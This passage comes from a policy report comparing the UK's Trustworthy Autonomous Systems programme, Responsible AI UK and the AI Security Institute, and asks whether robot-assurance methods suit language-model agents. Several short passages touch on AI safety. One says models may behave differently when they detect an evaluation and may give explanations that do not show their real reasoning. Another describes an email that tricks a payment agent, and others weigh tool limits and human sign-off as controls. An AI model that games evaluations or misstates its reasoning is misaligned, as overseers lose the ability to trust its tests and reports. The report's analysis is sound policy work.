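
Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is much smaller. *Vision to Reality* (RAi UK, 2024) put the organisation's total funding at £35 million, with more than £17 million already in projects. In January 2026, RAi UK divided just under £200,000 among 11 new projects, or about £18,000 each (RAi UK, 2026). Testing frontier models is expensive, so the difference in budgets reflects the government's priorities more than the quality of either body's work.

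AISI and RAi UK also have different remits. AISI tests new AI systems, researches their risks and develops technical standards. When the government renamed it, ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI works with the national security community (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). RAi UK's January grants funded work in healthcare, education, justice and sustainability.

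### What Responsible AI UK took over

RAi UK's most obvious inheritance from TAS is its leadership. RAi UK lists Gopal Ramchurn as both its chief executive and director of the TAS Hub. Wendy Hall, who ran the TAS skills programme, chaired the first meeting of RAi UK's international council with Sana Khareghani. Bashar Nuseibeh, who co-wrote *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, took charge of RAi UK's research in July 2025.

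Some methods also carried over to RAi UK. PHAWM, a project led from Glasgow, is building tools that let people with no background in AI audit the systems that affect them. One of its cases is software that estimates how likely a patient in Scotland is to need emergency hospital care in the next year. The project team says in RAi UK's *PHAWM* that the TAS Hub inspired its approach to responsible research. Abeywickrama et al. had called for engineers to specify the social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural rules that a system must follow in an emergency, and RAi UK's publications include a 2025 paper on specifying and verifying such rules for autonomous agents.

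The list also includes papers from the Hub's partnership with Good Systems, which RAi UK continued to fund. But much of the list is new, including studies of how language models handle mental health crises, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and how lawyers can evaluate these models. RAi UK's researchers had clearly moved towards language models, a technology that mostly came after TAS.

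In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) counted 157 publications and 36 influences on policy by August 2025. These are self-reported Researchfish figures, like those for TAS. RAi UK's online list includes three entries for the same paper on how students mark each other's assignments, and a paper on quantum computing in urology. The 36 policy influences come to about one per £1 million of total funding. The average for the fund behind TAS was higher, at 1.78, but RAi UK was little more than two years old and had not spent all its money.

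None of these results should count as an achievement of TAS. A successor run by the same people shows that UKRI was willing to fund them again. The June 2023 announcement came more than a year before the last TAS grants ended, so UKRI was judging the team on its plans and early work.

### Whether TAS fed the AI Security Institute

The best-documented connection is through Ramchurn, the director of TAS, who was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts prepared this review of the science of advanced AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and AISI provided the secretariat.

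It is a weak link between the two research programmes, however. RAi UK says Ramchurn's advice focused on AI sustainability, but TAS had most to offer on how to specify, verify or secure an autonomous system. RAi UK also presents the contribution as its own work rather than TAS's.

In October 2024 AISI and UKRI opened a joint grant scheme on "systemic" AI safety, meaning how hospitals, banks and other parts of society can cope with the risks of AI. TAS researchers were natural applicants. A grant to one of them would show that AISI valued TAS, rather than just the researcher, only if the project built on something TAS had produced.

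RAi UK also works with the science department, which includes AISI. But the department is large, and officials who read a consultation response on copyright may never speak to the people testing models for AISI. In November 2023, according to the University of Southampton, RAi UK was a founding partner of the AI Fringe, a series of public events held in London around the Bletchley summit. Two years later, one theme of RAi UK's new international council was building a network connecting research institutions with AI safety institutes.

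Direct influence is therefore unproven. The order of events isn't evidence of it, because AISI would have come after TAS whether or not anyone there had read a TAS paper. Better evidence would be an AISI test that uses a TAS method, or a former TAS researcher who brought such a method to AISI.

### Trustworthy or safe

The two bodies also reflect different ideas of what AI research should put first. Abeywickrama et al. treat safety as one part of trustworthiness, along with clear explanations, resistance to attack, good regulation and respect for human values. They add that people must be able to see that a system is safe. On their view, preventing collisions would not be enough to make a delivery robot trustworthy, because it might still film every front garden it passes or force wheelchair users into the road.

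The strongest recent support for this broad view comes from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that harm ethnic minorities most, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, neither of which needs a frontier model. The committee found that the government had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security, but that the law on other harms was "patchy and confused". RAi UK researchers gave evidence to the inquiry, so the committee was not entirely independent of the people whose approach it supports.

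AISI's first priority is severe harm from highly capable models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and that AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026, according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set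 out the principle that humans must always keep control of AI.

The argument for this order is that some harms cannot be undone. If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, it matters little that the model is also explainable and fair to every user. A long list of qualities can hide this by making each one look equally important. The TAS star rating partly avoided the problem because it required more independent evidence where a failure could do more harm.

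The disagreement depends on how likely catastrophic harm is in the next few years, and on whether anyone will deal with the ordinary harms if the main public body for AI risk does not. On the first question, AISI's position has grown stronger since TAS began. On the second, the human rights committee found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. AISI's argument concerns frontier models and does not assess TAS, but someone who accepts it would probably have spent the £33 million differently.

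Some philosophers object to the word "trust" itself. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them, since people feel betrayed when their trust is misplaced but only let down when a clock they relied on stops. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applied a similar distinction to AI, arguing that people can rely on it but cannot properly trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot be held responsible for what it does. Ryan was criticising the European Commission's expert group on AI and its guidelines for "trustworthy AI", rather than TAS.

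The same objection would apply to the TAS motto, which called for systems "trusted in practice", and even more to a remark by Abeywickrama et al. that the system should trust the human as well. It matters less for the technical work. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an ISO definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations in a way that others can verify and measure, which even a bridge could satisfy. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" in most of the engineering papers would lose little.

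The objection does matter when deciding who should answer for a failure. A passenger who says she trusted the car may forget the company that sold it. RAi UK reports that people who use public services tend to judge the public body rather than the firm that supplied its software. This suggests that much of what researchers measure as trust in a machine is trust in an institution. The responsibility projects that TAS added in 2022 were a sensible response to this.

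### Limits for a robot and limits for an agent

The most useful evidence on how well TAS methods have lasted is that 2025 paper, which RAi UK published in November with the European Trustworthy AI Association. It draws lessons from TAS, the French programme Confiance.ai and an April 2025 workshop. Ramchurn co-wrote it, which is a reason for caution about its praise of TAS but makes its account of what no longer works more convincing.

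Their main example of a method that works poorly is assurance based on an operational design domain, the stated conditions within which an automated system is meant to work safely. Abeywickrama et al. noted that most self-driving systems then being considered for use depended on setting these limits carefully, because without them nobody could specify exactly what the vehicle should do. RAi UK reports significant progress with this approach for classical machine learning (models trained for a particular task), although gaps remain even there.

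Suppose a company wants to run a delivery robot in one town. Its engineers might allow the robot on pavements at walking pace, in daylight or under street lamps, in dry weather or light rain. With two kinds of light, two kinds of weather and five kinds of pavement surface, there are 20 combinations, and the engineers can test the robot hundreds of times in each. They can require it to stop at least half a metre from anyone who steps in front of it. They can fit sensors that detect ice and heavy rain, so the robot pulls over and calls an operator when conditions exceed its limits.

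The engineers can then claim that the robot stops in time under these conditions, and others can check this. The claim could still be wrong, for example if a child ran out from behind a van faster than anyone did in the tests. But the engineers would know which condition they had missed, and could add it to the tests or narrow the limits.

Now suppose a small manufacturer uses an AI agent, a general-purpose language model with access to tools, to chase late deliveries. The agent reads the firm's email, checks its orders and can pay suppliers. People can write anything to it, in any language, so the engineers cannot list the conditions it will face the way they did for the robot. The firm may later ask the same agent to review a contract or fix the website, and the earlier tests will be of little use in predicting how well it does those tasks.

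It is also hard to detect when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. A sensor can measure ice, but an email telling the agent to pay a supplier's "new" bank account may use the same words whether the supplier or a thief wrote it.

The firm also learns less from testing the agent than from testing the robot. RAi UK notes that language models may change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and that their explanations do not necessarily show why they acted as they did. A robot's brakes work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, so a thousand successful stops are stronger evidence than a thousand successful tests of the agent. The firm cannot make up the difference by asking the agent for its reasons.

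One solution is to limit what the agent can do. The firm could let it read messages only from known suppliers, block payments above £200 and require a member of staff to approve any change of bank details. Engineers can check these rules with conventional methods because ordinary software enforces them, not the language model. RAi UK similarly suggests that AI systems with a focused purpose may be more useful and accurate than models designed to do everything. The TAS work on exact specifications is still valuable for this approach.

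These limits make a general-purpose agent less useful, since a firm buys one partly because it can do jobs that nobody planned. They also depend on the people who approve the agent's actions. Ramchurn had proposed to the House of Lords that machines should need permission when a mistake could be serious. An RAi UK project has since mapped 70 AI tools that the police and criminal justice system in England and Wales use, test or develop. It found that human oversight often exists in name only, and that people may stop checking tools that are nearly always right (RAi UK, 2026). Someone who has seen the agent get the bank details right 99 times will probably check the hundredth request only briefly.

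The limits also protect only the firm that sets them. A criminal who uses the same model to plan a cyberattack will not set a payment cap. AISI therefore tests the models themselves, and methods designed for one machine in one setting cannot replace that work.

Co-design, in which the people who will use a system help design it, has lasted better. It doesn't depend on knowing every condition in advance, and participants in the National Highways workshops could have discussed a chatbot as easily as a road-building machine. RAi UK says that TAS and healthcare projects demonstrated that working with experts in a field produces more trustworthy and usable AI. But in its paper RAi UK also calls for more evaluation of how co-design affects trustworthiness, so "demonstrated" is probably too strong. A hospital can invite its nurses to help design a triage robot, but developers of general-purpose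 models rarely use co-design, partly because they have no obvious group to invite from among hundreds of millions of users.

### Whether TAS should have covered language models

The case against the scope of TAS is that the programme prepared Britain for the wrong kind of AI. None of its six nodes focused on language models. When ministers became concerned about frontier AI in 2023, they set up a new institution, and TAS had no ready method for testing frontier models.

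Defenders of the scope can point to real connections with frontier AI. The programme's definition of an autonomous system covers an AI agent that issues refunds with little supervision as well as it covers a drone. Abeywickrama et al. had asked what part pre-trained models should play in medical software, and Mindgard, which the Security node claims as a spin-out, works on the security of AI. But the definition is broad enough to include almost any automated system, so the programme deserves little credit for including AI agents. Its central method for assuring robots still fails on these agents.

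Timing is a better defence of the programme's scope. UKRI had already designed TAS by May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, the language model that first showed many researchers what the approach could do. A programme built around language models would also have left less money for vehicles and medical devices, which still need assurance. Britain's self-driving vehicles, for example, will need stated operating limits however capable chatbots become.

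That defence weakens after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The nodes had fixed topics and staff on contracts, so they could not easily have changed course, but the Hub could choose new small projects as the field changed. Its later grants are a fairer test of how TAS responded than the subjects UKRI picked in 2019. A small project would have been a good way to find out whether an operational design domain could work for a language model. The answer would have been most useful to ministers in 2023, while they were deciding what their new institute should do.
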